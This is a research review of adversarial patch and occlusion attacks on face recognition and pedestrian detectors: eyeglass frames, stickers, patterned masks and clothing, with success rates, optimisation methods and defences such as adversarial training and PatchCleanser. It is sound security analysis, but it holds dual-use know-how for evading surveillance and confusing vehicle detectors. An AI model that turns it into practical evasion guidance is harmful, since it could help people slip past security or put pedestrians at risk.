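Patches are normally visible, unlike most pixel-level changes. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) explains that a change confined to a small area must be strong to succeed. A visible patch can still pass for vandalism or an ordinary accessory.

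An attack's visibility also depends on more than the size of the region it changes. *IAP* (2025) presents a patch attack designed to change one region too subtly for people to notice. By the definitions used here, such a patch hardly occludes anything, because the object remains visible through it. Conversely, a pixel-level attack with a high limit on pixel changes can cover an image in obvious noise.

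When judging a model's failure, the more important difference is whether the image still contains the evidence for the right answer. After a faint pixel-level attack, a person can still recognise the face, so the model had enough information and used it badly. An opaque mask removes the mouth and nose from the image. If the visible part of the face fits two people equally well, even a perfect model cannot tell them apart and can at best report that it is uncertain.

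Most adversarial patches fall between these cases. A sticker on a stop sign hides some red paint but leaves the shape and most of the lettering, so a driver can still read the sign. If the model fails, the cause is probably the sticker's pattern rather than the missing paint. With a large patch over a face, both causes are plausible.

### FACESEC: both kinds of attack on the same systems

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, tested five face recognition systems against attacks of both kinds. They wrote all of them as versions of one problem:

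maximise L(f(x + M × δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The mask M marks where the attacker may change the image. FACESEC distinguishes three categories of attack by the region that can be changed, the limit on the change, and how fine the pattern can be.

- **Digital attacks** can change every pixel, but each value by at most 8 steps.
- **Pixel-level physically realizable attacks** can change each value by up to 255 steps, but only inside a small region. One version uses eyeglass frames, and the other uses stickers on the cheeks and forehead that cover about 20% of the image.
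- **Grid-level physically realizable attacks** put a pattern on a face mask. Cloth cannot reproduce fine detail, so the attacker chooses only 128 colours, arranged in a grid of 16 by 8 cells. Software enlarges the grid and fits it to the face.

"Physically realizable" means somebody could make the object. Tong and colleagues did not print or wear any such objects, so their results don't account for distance, angle and light.

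In the main tests, each system learned to recognise 100 people, and the attacks tried to make it misidentify one photo of each person (dodging). When the attacker had full knowledge of the system, every attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on every system. The mask attacker achieved this by adjusting 384 numbers (three for each of 128 colours), while the digital attacker could adjust 150,528.

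The attacks' success rates differed much more when the attacker knew neither the system's design nor its training data and had to prepare the attack on substitute models. The table shows the rates for this case.

| System | Digital, whole image | Eyeglass frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 23% | 5% | 26% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 13% | 1% | 30% |
| ArcFace18 | 87% | 6% | 1% | 27% |
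| ArcFace50 | 87% | 9% | 0% | 29% |
| ArcFace101 | 81% | 3% | 4% | 26% |

The stickers cover a fifth of the image whether or not the attacker knows the system, but their success rate falls from 94–100% to 0–5% when the attacker doesn't know it. Almost all of their effect must therefore come from a pattern tuned to the particular model, rather than from covering the cheeks and forehead.

The face mask keeps more of its effect, perhaps because it covers the nose and mouth, which these systems use. Its coarse colours may also transfer better between models. Testing an ordinary mask of the same shape could have separated these explanations, but Tong and colleagues report no such test.

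When attackers had no knowledge of the system, none of the three wearable attacks made it mistake the wearer for a chosen person more than 2% of the time, while the digital attack did so in 11 to 23% of cases. Covering a face rarely helps with impersonation, so these results fit the idea that part of the mask's effect comes from hiding the face.

Whether digital attacks work better than occlusion attacks on an unfamiliar system can depend on the system. Tong and colleagues also tested systems that compare two photos of people who were not in the training data. In this setting, the digital attack succeeded against VGGFace 26% of the time, compared with 56% for stickers, 67% for masks and 79% for eyeglass frames. Against FaceNet, the digital attack succeeded 55% of the time, about as often as the frames (54%) and much more often than the stickers (13%).

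Masks worked clearly better than the digital attack when one pattern had to work for many people. When the attacker knew the system fully and used a single pattern for 20 faces, masks succeeded 56 to 91% of the time, while the digital attack fell to 3 to 21%. The published mask results for ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are identical at every group size, which may be a copying error, but masks also did better on the other three systems. Someone could make one mask and give copies to a group.

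The same formula can produce both kinds of attack. If M covers the whole image and the limit is 8, the result is a pixel-level attack. If M covers a pair of glasses frames and the limit is 255, the same optimisation produces what many researchers would call an occlusion attack. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) similarly creates its patches by running ordinary PGD inside a rectangle.

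Many "occlusion attacks" optimise pixels within one region of the image, and some don't cover the object at all. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes the LaVAN attack, which usually puts its patch on the background, away from the main object. When it does, the object is fully visible, so occlusion can't be the cause of a failure.

To measure how much of an attack's success is due to occlusion, a tester can replace the optimised pattern with plain grey, keeping the same shape and position, and run the test again. If a patterned mask causes errors on 90 of 100 faces and a grey one on 25, covering the face can explain about 25 of the errors, and the other 65 or so depend on the pattern.

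## Which occlusion attacks have been shown on faces and pedestrians, and how realistic are they?

Researchers have used glasses, stickers, masks and clothing to hide people from software or make it mistake them for someone else. Much of this work is digital simulation, in which a program pastes the object into existing photos. In physical tests, researchers make the object and film it, but they usually run the images through a model on their own computer. Fewer tests use deployed systems, with the cameras, software and thresholds that a real attacker would face. A 90% success rate against a deployed system is much stronger evidence of danger than the same rate in a digital simulation.

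### Printed eyeglass frames

The best-known attack on face recognition comes from *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned fronts for eyeglasses, at about 22 cents each, and fixed them to real frames. They had full knowledge of the networks they attacked and optimised each pattern on many photos of the person who would wear it.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses. One network could recognise ten people and the other 143, and both groups included the wearers. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved slightly. The team took 30 to 50 photos per test. Without the glasses, both networks recognised the wearers in every photo.

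Dodging worked in 97 to 100% of photos in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the glasses at first failed in every photo. The wearer in that test was the only person in the smaller network's training data who normally wore glasses, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with him. Larger frames, which filled 10% of the image instead of 6%, raised his success rate to 80%.

Success at impersonation depended heavily on the target. The table's last column counts a success only if the network's confidence also exceeded a threshold. The team set the thresholds so that each network still accepted about 92% of genuine users.

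| People the network knows | Wearer | Target | Success rate | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | Woman, 24 | A male colleague | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Sharif and colleagues suggest that one success in six may be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. But if the door used the threshold, those two wearers would probably never have got in. A test of 30 to 50 photos could still miss a success rate of a few per cent.

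The networks were also easier targets than a modern border gate. The larger one had a false acceptance rate of about 0.4% at its threshold, roughly 4,000 times the one-in-a-million rate at which NIST compares algorithms. When the team tried to eliminate false acceptances, the network accepted only 41% of genuine users.

Two years later, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) presented a new way to design such glasses and concluded that these attacks were more dangerous than earlier work had shown.

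### Ordinary stickers and patterned masks

An attacker may not need a computed pattern. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used colourful stickers of the kind people already own and optimised only their position and angle on the face, so the stickers are plain occluders at a chosen place. They kept the stickers off the eyes and mouth, partly so that the system could still check for blinking and other signs of a live person.

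The attacker in this study could not see inside the network but could submit photos and read the scores. Successful attacks took about 440 to 870 queries on average. In digital tests on 1,000 photos from each of two collections, dodging succeeded in 43 to 82% of cases, depending on the sticker, the network and the collection. Impersonation succeeded in 30 to 51%, but the target was always the person the network already ranked as second most likely, so these rates are little evidence of how often an attacker could impersonate a person of their choice.

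Nine people then wore real stickers and turned their heads in front of a camera. The networks misidentified them in 82 to 98% of video frames. The video results do not show that the attack works better in reality than on a computer, because they cover only selected people, perhaps ones for whom the search had already found a good position. When the search did not account for how a flat sticker bends on a cheek, the success rate fell to between 33 and 60%.

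Wei and colleagues also report that their stickers succeeded more often than optimised patterns on hats and glasses, which worked in only 10 to 29% of digital tests. The comparison is uneven because the sticker attacker could query the target network hundreds of times, while the patterns were prepared on a different network.

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity, points out that patterned masks became more plausible when the pandemic made face coverings normal. Some carry a single pattern meant to work for many wearers. Others are meant to look like ordinary patterned masks while making the system recognise the wearer as a particular other person.

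### Tests on commercial systems

The 2016 glasses study included a test on Face++, a commercial online recognition service, which the researchers had trained to recognise ten people. They added the glasses to photos digitally, so nobody wore them in front of a camera. All four attempted impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. For dodging, randomly coloured glasses worked immediately on several photos, so dodging did not always require optimisation.

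Some later attacks have worked on physical products. *Face De-Identification* mentions physical tests in which three-dimensional masks got past four commercial services for detecting fake faces, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. This is stronger evidence than a result on a laboratory network, but the number of systems does not show how many attempts each one took or how many people could wear the mask successfully.

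*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) presents a dodging attack on commercial face recognition cameras, in which the attacker displays a pattern on a phone screen. The researchers could not inspect the cameras' software. In a live demonstration, visitors upload a photo and receive their own patterns. This can show that a camera is vulnerable, but measuring how often the attack works takes repeated trials. If the phone covers part of the face, those trials should include the same phone with a grey screen, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of the occlusion. The paper also notes that researchers rarely test closed commercial cameras, so high success rates on public networks may be a poor guide to products.

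An attack's success also depends on the type of camera. Some systems photograph faces in near-infrared light, which people cannot see. According to *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), attacks designed for visible light carry over poorly to these systems, so an attacker who doesn't know the camera type might prepare the wrong pattern. An earlier attack used printed glasses against infrared recognition, but the glasses were conspicuous in ordinary light. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) adds that patterned glasses and stickers are sensitive to how the camera captures them, and that ordinary users may struggle to make good enough copies.

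### From a cardboard square to a T-shirt

Hiding a whole person from a detector requires a larger object. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised a pattern for a square about 40 cm wide that a person holds in front of the body. They attacked YOLOv2, an early detector in the YOLO family.

They first pasted the square onto people in the INRIA dataset of pedestrian photos. The test included only people whom the detector had found in the original photos, so the miss rate without a square was 0%. Their best pattern made the detector miss about 74% of these people, and a square filled with random noise made it miss about 13%. Covering part of the body with an arbitrary picture therefore explains only a small share of the failures.

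Thys and colleagues then printed the pattern and filmed people holding it. The detector often missed them, but the researchers published example footage without a success rate. The person had to hold the pattern in the right position, and the patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

A T-shirt leaves the hands free, but its pattern stretches and folds as the wearer moves. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) describes a shirt designed to cope with this. In videos of people walking outdoors, it succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 17% for a shirt whose pattern was made using Thys and colleagues' method. With people and places not used to design the pattern, the shirt succeeded 59% of the time against YOLOv2 and 48% against Faster R-CNN. Success rates were about ten percentage points lower in physical tests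 than in digital ones.

Whether 47% is enough depends on how the detector's output is used. If it means that the detector misses the wearer in 47% of video frames, an alarm that goes off after a single detection would probably still catch this person within a second. The chance of staying hidden for ten frames in a row would be about 1 in 1,900 if failures were independent, but the real chance is higher because neighbouring frames look alike. The per-frame rate therefore doesn't tell us how likely a burglar is to cross a whole yard unseen.

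Patterns on the chest also stop working when the wearer turns away. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced a pattern that can cover a whole garment. T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from the printed cloth fooled detectors from several angles. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) introduced patterns that resemble ordinary camouflage. Volunteers gave the resulting T-shirt a high score for looking natural. The pattern worked well on some, but not all, of the detectors it had not been designed for.

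### What the patches of 2026 add

In *AdvTiles* (August 2026), Wang, Long and colleagues assembled camouflage for a T-shirt and trousers from many small tiles. They simulated a person wearing the clothes, seen from various angles and distances, in street scenes with sun, rain, dusk and darkness. In these simulations, the clothing had an average success rate of 86.2% across a range of detectors, including recent YOLO models. They also made the clothes and tested them in the real world.

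In the same paper's comparison, the method of Thys and colleagues succeeded only 12.6% of the time, although its pattern once hid 74% of people from YOLOv2. Newer detectors may be harder to fool, but the success rate also depends on the test setup, which changed. In 2019, the square always faced the camera, near the centre of the body. In the 2026 simulation, the camera moved around the person, which favours clothing that covers the body from all sides.

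The 2019 method looks much stronger in a study from April 2026. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* introduces TriPatch, a patch that lowers a detector's confidence scores, shifts its boxes away from the person, and interferes with the step that removes duplicate boxes. The researchers pasted the patch onto photos and counted each detector's performance on the original photos as 100%. On the INRIA dataset, TriPatch lowered average precision to 7% for YOLOv8 and 28% for Faster R-CNN. The 2019 method lowered it to 16% and 39%, so it already caused most of the drop.

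In those comparisons, the researchers had designed the patch for the detector under attack. An outsider is more likely to design it on one detector and use it on another. The study tests all combinations of eight detectors, but its table and text disagree about which detector the patch was designed on and which it was tested on. The text's version seems more plausible, because the scores then depend mainly on the detector under attack. On that reading, patches are weaker against an unfamiliar detector but still lower its score considerably. Patches made for other detectors lowered Faster R-CNN to between 32 and 44%, and YOLOv9 to between 15 and 26%, compared with 7% for YOLOv9 with a patch made for it.

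The physical test is much weaker evidence. Volunteers wore a printed 24 by 24 cm patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned by 30 degrees, with 20 attempts for each combination of distance and angle. Even if 18 of the 20 had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99%.

They call 1.5 metres a far range for surveillance, but it is very close for a camera on a building. A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 11 metres to stop, by the calculation used earlier for a child who steps out. At that distance, the patch would look only about a seventh as wide as at 1.5 metres, so the test cannot show whether the patch would make a car hit somebody.

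Pasting a patch into a photo can also overstate how well the patch works. Yuan and Zhang compared pasted patches with photographs of real ones and found that at close range and steep angles, the simulated patch could have a high success rate where the printed patch almost never worked. A flat digital overlay can show details that a real surface would hide when seen from the side. In their own reconstructions of Waymo driving scenes, a patch's effect depended on the viewing direction and the model.

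### How much the pattern contributes

The TriPatch comparison has no plain patch of the same size, but a second study from April 2026 includes one. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pasted patches onto the centres of many kinds of object, including people and vehicles. The table shows average precision on MS-COCO, a large photo collection, where lower scores mean more damage.

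| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| White | 53.8% | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Random noise | 60.1% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| Method of Zhu and colleagues | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

Zhu and colleagues optimised their patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so SSD was the only detector tested that the patch wasn't optimised on. SSD still scored 20 points lower with the patch than with a white square, which shows that the pattern's effect carried over to SSD and went beyond covering the object. Without scores for uncovered objects, we can't tell how much the grey and white squares lowered the scores.

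These figures cover all kinds of objects and do not include a miss rate for pedestrians. The team also printed the patches and photographed them on vehicles and people, but published pictures of the results without success rates.

### Who would want to be invisible?

People may want to avoid surveillance to cross a yard without setting off a burglar alarm, to enter a building they are banned from, or to shop without being recognised in every store. Sharif and colleagues mention the last motive. Glasses would be easier to pass off as innocent than a large cardboard square because, as they point out, the wearer can blame any failure on the software.

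Such a person may be safer avoiding detection than being mistaken for someone else. At an airport, a false match could attract an officer's attention or cast suspicion on an innocent person. If the software never detects the face, there may be no match for an officer to check.

Armed forces might also be interested. Several of the researchers behind the tiled camouflage, including both corresponding authors, work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, though their paper discusses surveillance and security systems in general.

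A pedestrian, by contrast, has little reason to be invisible to a car, so the danger would have to come from a third party or an accident. A third party could put a patch on something else in the street. Zhu and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator by placing patches on the backs and sides of trucks. The detector drew boxes in the wrong places and detected objects that were not there. The results suggest that a patterned truck could cause detection errors, but they do not establish that the detector would miss a pedestrian near the truck.

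Clothing made to hide people from security cameras could endanger them when they cross a road. The pattern might also work on a car's detector, even if nobody meant to attack a car. The 2026 results make such a transfer plausible in principle, but the digital tests do not show how likely it is at driving distances. A car with radar or lidar could also detect the person with those sensors.

### The easiest way past a camera

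Even an attacker with a motive may not need a computed pattern. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers should first ask what an attacker wants and is able to do, and then consider the simplest way to succeed. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over or put a bag on it, which is easier than spending days designing stickers and works in any light, from any angle and against any detector.

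Some of the examples simply use occlusion. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could hide the licence plate with simulated mud or a retractable cover. Neither software nor a person looking at the photo could then read the plate, whereas an alteration that fools only the software would fail as soon as a person looked.

Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised research on defences against small pixel changes. They could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker would need a change that people cannot distinguish from the original. That objection does not apply to patches, which are visible, but attackers can still choose simpler methods. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker at a guarded entrance would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard, to glasses that fool only the software.

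The same reasoning suggests that someone who wants to avoid recognition by an unguarded camera would start with an ordinary mask, perhaps with sunglasses and a hat. A third party who wanted to hide a child from a car could park a van between them. This requires no knowledge of the detector, and the van also blocks a human driver's view.

The masks and wigs that people used against the identity-checking service ID.me fit this prediction. But fraud records include only the attempts that somebody noticed. If a patterned pair of glasses worked, the operator might see only an unfamiliar face and have nothing to report.

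Masks may also be getting less effective, since the best algorithm in the December 2023 results of NIST's test recognised almost everyone in digitally added masks. A mask alone would usually fail to fool that algorithm, at least in a clear photo taken at a gate. A blurred picture from a ceiling camera would be harder to match. As recognition of masked faces improves, an attacker has to cover more of the face, which attracts more attention, or try a more elaborate method.

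### When a plain cover is not enough

The need to avoid suspicion limits which methods an attacker can use. In one scenario from Gilmer and colleagues, guards do not know the banned people by sight but admit only people whose faces are mostly uncovered. A mask would fail there even if it defeated the software. An unattended gate could impose a similar check by staying closed when someone's face is covered.

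In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?*, Saha and Sim (2022) studied an attacker who has to pass a guard. They assumed that the guard would notice a photo or a mask at once. Gilmer and colleagues were more optimistic about disguises. Saha and Sim's attacker could change only features such as facial hair, scars, glasses and expression. They used synthesised photos of three people to search for combinations of these changes that would make a system accept the attacker.

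The attackers in Saha and Sim's study used no printed pattern, but they could often find a combination that matched somebody among the people with access, which is enough to open a door. They could impersonate a chosen person only when attacker and target already looked similar, for example in race and gender, so they had little control over whose identity the system would assign.

The guard's reaction to patterned glasses is harder to predict. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how noticeable their glasses were to other people. Volunteers rated how natural the camouflage T-shirt looked, which is a different task from watching an entrance for suspicious behaviour. In a useful test, guards would do their normal work while some visitors wore patterned objects and others wore ordinary ones.

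Simple covering falls short most clearly in impersonation, because a scarf does not supply the features of another face. A patterned object can push the score towards a target, as some of the glasses made by Sharif and colleagues did. Tong and colleagues found that accurate knowledge of the network's design helps an attacker who cannot inspect the system much more than knowledge of its training data. A company that builds its product on a well-known public design may therefore reveal the more useful information, even if it keeps its training photos secret.

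A tester can also have good reasons to study an attack that nobody is likely to carry out. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, partly dissented in it. He argued that the danger of an error depends more on whether an attacker can find it easily, repeat it reliably and use it on many models than on what share of all possible inputs it makes up. A patch that fools several detectors has these properties, and it reveals a weakness that the detectors share.

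Goodfellow argued that designers should estimate how often an attacker will be present, rather than assume that one always or never will be. In one example with pixel-level attacks, a model trained to resist them made more errors on ordinary images and was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A service that checks identities online might see attacks that often. Very few pedestrians wear adversarial patches, so a car's designer would have little reason to accept a detector that resists patches but misses more pedestrians in ordinary traffic.

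## Do defences against pixel-level attacks also stop occlusion attacks?

Defences against pixel-level attacks, which add errors on ordinary images, mostly did not protect face recognition from patterned glasses and stickers when Wu and colleagues tested them. Newer work on person detectors has found that some protection carries over, but this depends on the detector, and attackers who know about the defence can undo most of it.

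### Two defences built for pixel-level attacks

A model normally learns by adjusting its weights θ to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training sets it a harder problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The part in brackets is the pixel-level attack described earlier. For each batch of training images, the software runs PGD against the current model and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attacks are new for every batch, so memorising one pattern is not enough to lower the loss.

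Wu and colleagues trained models against pixel changes of up to 4 and 8 steps out of 255. Training made no progress with a limit of 16, so they also tried curriculum adversarial training, which starts with a limit of 4 and doubles it after each round, up to 32.

Randomized smoothing trains the model on images with random noise instead of computed attacks. To classify a new photo, the software makes many copies with different noise (1,000 in these tests), runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the photo is faint compared with the noise, so it can change the model's answer on only some of the copies. The method works best against attacks with a limited l2 norm.

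### Glasses and stickers against hardened models

The face model was a version of the VGGFace network that recognised ten people. The attacker knew the model and optimised a pattern for eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the image.

None of the adversarially trained models did well once the attacker had more than about 20 rounds to optimise the pattern. The best one, trained with a limit of 8, recognised fewer than 40% of faces under strong attack and fewer than 70% with no attack. Curriculum training preserved more accuracy on unattacked faces but gave much less protection against the glasses. The smoothed models' accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and was often close to zero under strong ones.

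To check whether the defences had failed to learn, Wu and colleagues attacked the same kinds of models with the changes they were built to resist. The table shows accuracy on faces under a pixel-level attack with 20 rounds of PGD.

| Model | No attack | Up to 4 steps | Up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Curriculum training, limit 8 | 96.2% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
| Curriculum training, limit 16 | 90.6% | 83.8% | 73.6% |

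Smoothing also worked against pixel-level attacks. Against a change with an l2 norm of 3, the undefended model was right 3% of the time and the best smoothed model 83%. The defences' robustness to pixel-level attacks did not carry over to attacks that use glasses.

The size of the changes helps to explain this. The frames contain roughly 9,800 colour values. If the attacker changes each by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the l2 norm of the change is about 49. The largest attack in the smoothing test was about a sixteenth of that size, assuming the test used the same scale, as is usual for this method.

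The results on traffic signs were less one-sided. The attacker placed small patterned stickers on 40 photos of stop signs. After 1,000 rounds of optimisation, the undefended model recognised 25% of the signs, the best adversarially trained model 42.5% and the best smoothed model 62.5%. With only 40 photos, the gain from adversarial training was seven signs.

### Training against a rectangle

Glasses and stickers have little in common except that both cover part of the object, so Wu and colleagues trained models against a patterned rectangle of fixed size.

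1. The software places a grey rectangle on the photo, records the model's loss, moves the rectangle and repeats. On a 224 by 224 pixel face, a rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels fits in 875 positions if it moves five pixels at a time.
2. It keeps the position with the highest loss.
3. It runs PGD inside the rectangle, typically for 30 or 50 rounds, and may change each value by up to 127.5 steps.

Choosing the rectangle's place before optimising its pattern saves a lot of computing, because the software optimises only one pattern per photo. But this method may miss the strongest attack, since the worst place for a grey rectangle is not necessarily the worst place for a patterned one. A faster version computes how sensitive the loss is to each pixel, adds up the squared sensitivities inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only in the 30 places with the highest totals.

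The defence is ordinary adversarial training that uses this attack instead of the pixel-level one. It clearly outperformed the older defences against the eyeglass frames, even though the model never trained on anything shaped like glasses. Rectangles of 100 by 50 and 70 by 70 pixels worked about equally well if the software optimised their content for long enough.

On the stop signs, the new training raised accuracy under the strongest attack to 90.5% with the full search and 84% with the faster one. But it lowered accuracy on unaltered signs of all kinds from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search and 95.8% with the faster one.

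A third test used a square patch, placed at random on the face and designed to make the model identify the face as a specific other person. The table shows the model's accuracy by the share of the image the patch covered.

| Model | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Pixel-level adversarial training | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
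| Randomized smoothing | 98.8% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Trained on 100 × 50 rectangles | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Trained on 70 × 70 rectangles | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

Both pixel-level defences did worse than no defence against the smallest patch. Training on rectangles that covered about 10% of the image worked very well against patches covering up to 15%, but most of the protection was gone at 25%. A defender who underestimates the attacker's patch size could therefore be badly exposed.

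All these attacks were digital, which probably favours the attacker, so the defence might do better against real glasses. The tasks are a more serious limitation, because telling ten people apart is far easier than comparing travellers with passport photos, and the gains may not be as large there. The tests also cover only the attacks that the researchers ran, and a better search might find attacks that theirs missed.

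### Proving that no patch can succeed

Wu and colleagues left open whether a defender could prove resistance to such attacks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to prove it for image classifiers. Their method covers parts of the image with blank squares, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

1. The software classifies the image once with each blank in place. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
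2. If they disagree, it takes each blank that led to a minority answer, leaves it in place, and adds every blank in turn as a second one.
3. If all the answers with two blanks match the minority answer, it returns that answer. Otherwise it discards it.
4. If no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose a sticker makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The software covers part of the image with each of 36 blanks in turn. With 35 of them, enough of the sticker remains visible that the model still outputs "speed limit". The other blank hides the sticker, so the model outputs "stop". The software then keeps that blank in place and tries adding each of the others. The model outputs "stop" every time because the sticker is still hidden, so the software returns "stop".

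If the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of blanks, the software provably returns the correct answer whatever the attacker prints on the patch. Some blank hides the patch completely, which leaves the same picture as the clean image under that blank. At least one first-round answer is therefore correct, so the first round cannot produce a unanimous wrong answer. A wrong minority answer fails the second round because one of the second blanks hides the patch and restores the correct answer. If the wrong answer is in the majority, the correct one is in the minority and passes the second round, because its blank already hides the patch.

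A tester can certify a photo by checking all the pairs of blanks on the clean version, without computing an attack. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, the best version classified 83.9% of clean photos correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same model without the defence. It certified 62.1% of photos against any square patch covering 2% of the image.

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size, and the guarantee does not apply if the real patch is larger. For a patch covering 2% of the image (32 by 32 pixels), each of the 36 blanks must measure 64 by 64 pixels to leave no gaps, which is four times the area of the patch. The model must then recognise the object with up to 16% of the image missing. For a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, the certified share falls to 20.5%.

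The number and shape of the patches also matter. In a smaller test on 500 photos, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Eyeglass frames would be hard for this method to handle, because a rectangle large enough to hide them would also hide the eyes.

*PatchCleanser* took about 0.67 seconds per image. A faster setting with fewer blanks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of photos. Video at 30 frames per second allows 0.03 seconds per frame, so Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames. Later defences nevertheless commonly build on *PatchCleanser*, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to images with several labels.

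This kind of certificate applies to labelled test photos, but a camera in use may receive photos that already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier defences based on blanks can never certify a photo whose patch fools the underlying model, even when the defence recovers the right answer. Their own method uses up to four blanks at once to account for one patch already in the photo and another that might be added.

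In tests on ImageNet photos attacked with 16-by-16-pixel patches, about 0.5% of the image, the method returned a certified correct answer for 35.1% of the photos that fooled the underlying model. The earlier method certified none. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, the share fell to 24.8%. Certifying the 50,000 validation photos took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each. An operator could act automatically on the certified answers but would have to treat most attacked photos as uncertain.

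### Person detectors and attackers who adapt

Most practical defences for person detectors look for regions that resemble a patch and erase or soften them before detection, but they offer no proof of robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using patches from 13 attack methods. Average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with the best one, NutNet.

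In that comparison, the attackers had designed their patches for the detector and ignored the defence. When Zheng and colleagues let attackers take the defence into account, several defences lost much of their effect. PAD remained effective, but it needs about 30 seconds per image. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

The two certified defences in the study scored lower than the best uncertified ones. With one patch per scene, the certified ObjectSeeker scored 69.2% on the detector YOLOv3 and the uncertified NutNet scored 87.4%. But this test apparently did not use patches adapted to NutNet, whereas ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers adapted patches that meet its assumptions about size and number. The scores are therefore weak evidence of which defence would do better against a determined attacker.

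Pixel-level adversarial training does better on person detectors than the face results suggest. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested it against attackers who had full knowledge of each defended model. The attacks were digital versions of the printed square of Thys and colleagues and of two kinds of patterned clothing. The table shows average precision for people under attack. The rows labelled "combined" show a new method that trains on patches and pixel-level changes together.

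| Detector | Training | Printed square | Repeating cloth pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Pixel-level | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | Combined | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | Pixel-level | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | Combined | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
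| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR | Pixel-level | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR | Combined | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

On Faster R-CNN, training against pixel-level attacks helped against all three occlusion attacks, a square and two kinds of clothing. Ten defences designed for patches scored no more than 6% against either kind of clothing, although two of them did slightly better than pixel-level training against the square. But pixel-level training made the square more effective on FCOS and gave DN-DETR no protection against clothing, so a developer can't know whether it will help a particular detector without testing it.

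The combined method adds a faint change of at most 4 steps to the whole image and a stronger one of up to 64 steps inside small areas on each object. It picks the areas where a change would affect the loss most. When trained with patches alone, Faster R-CNN reached 35.4% against the square, no better than the undefended detector, and under 2% against clothing.

This result is puzzling because training on patches alone worked so well for Wu and colleagues. They searched for the most damaging position for each rectangle, while Li and colleagues placed patches at random in the version without pixel-level changes. Li and colleagues also used weaker training patches, and their detector had to find many objects of different sizes rather than identify one of ten faces. Any of these differences could explain the result.

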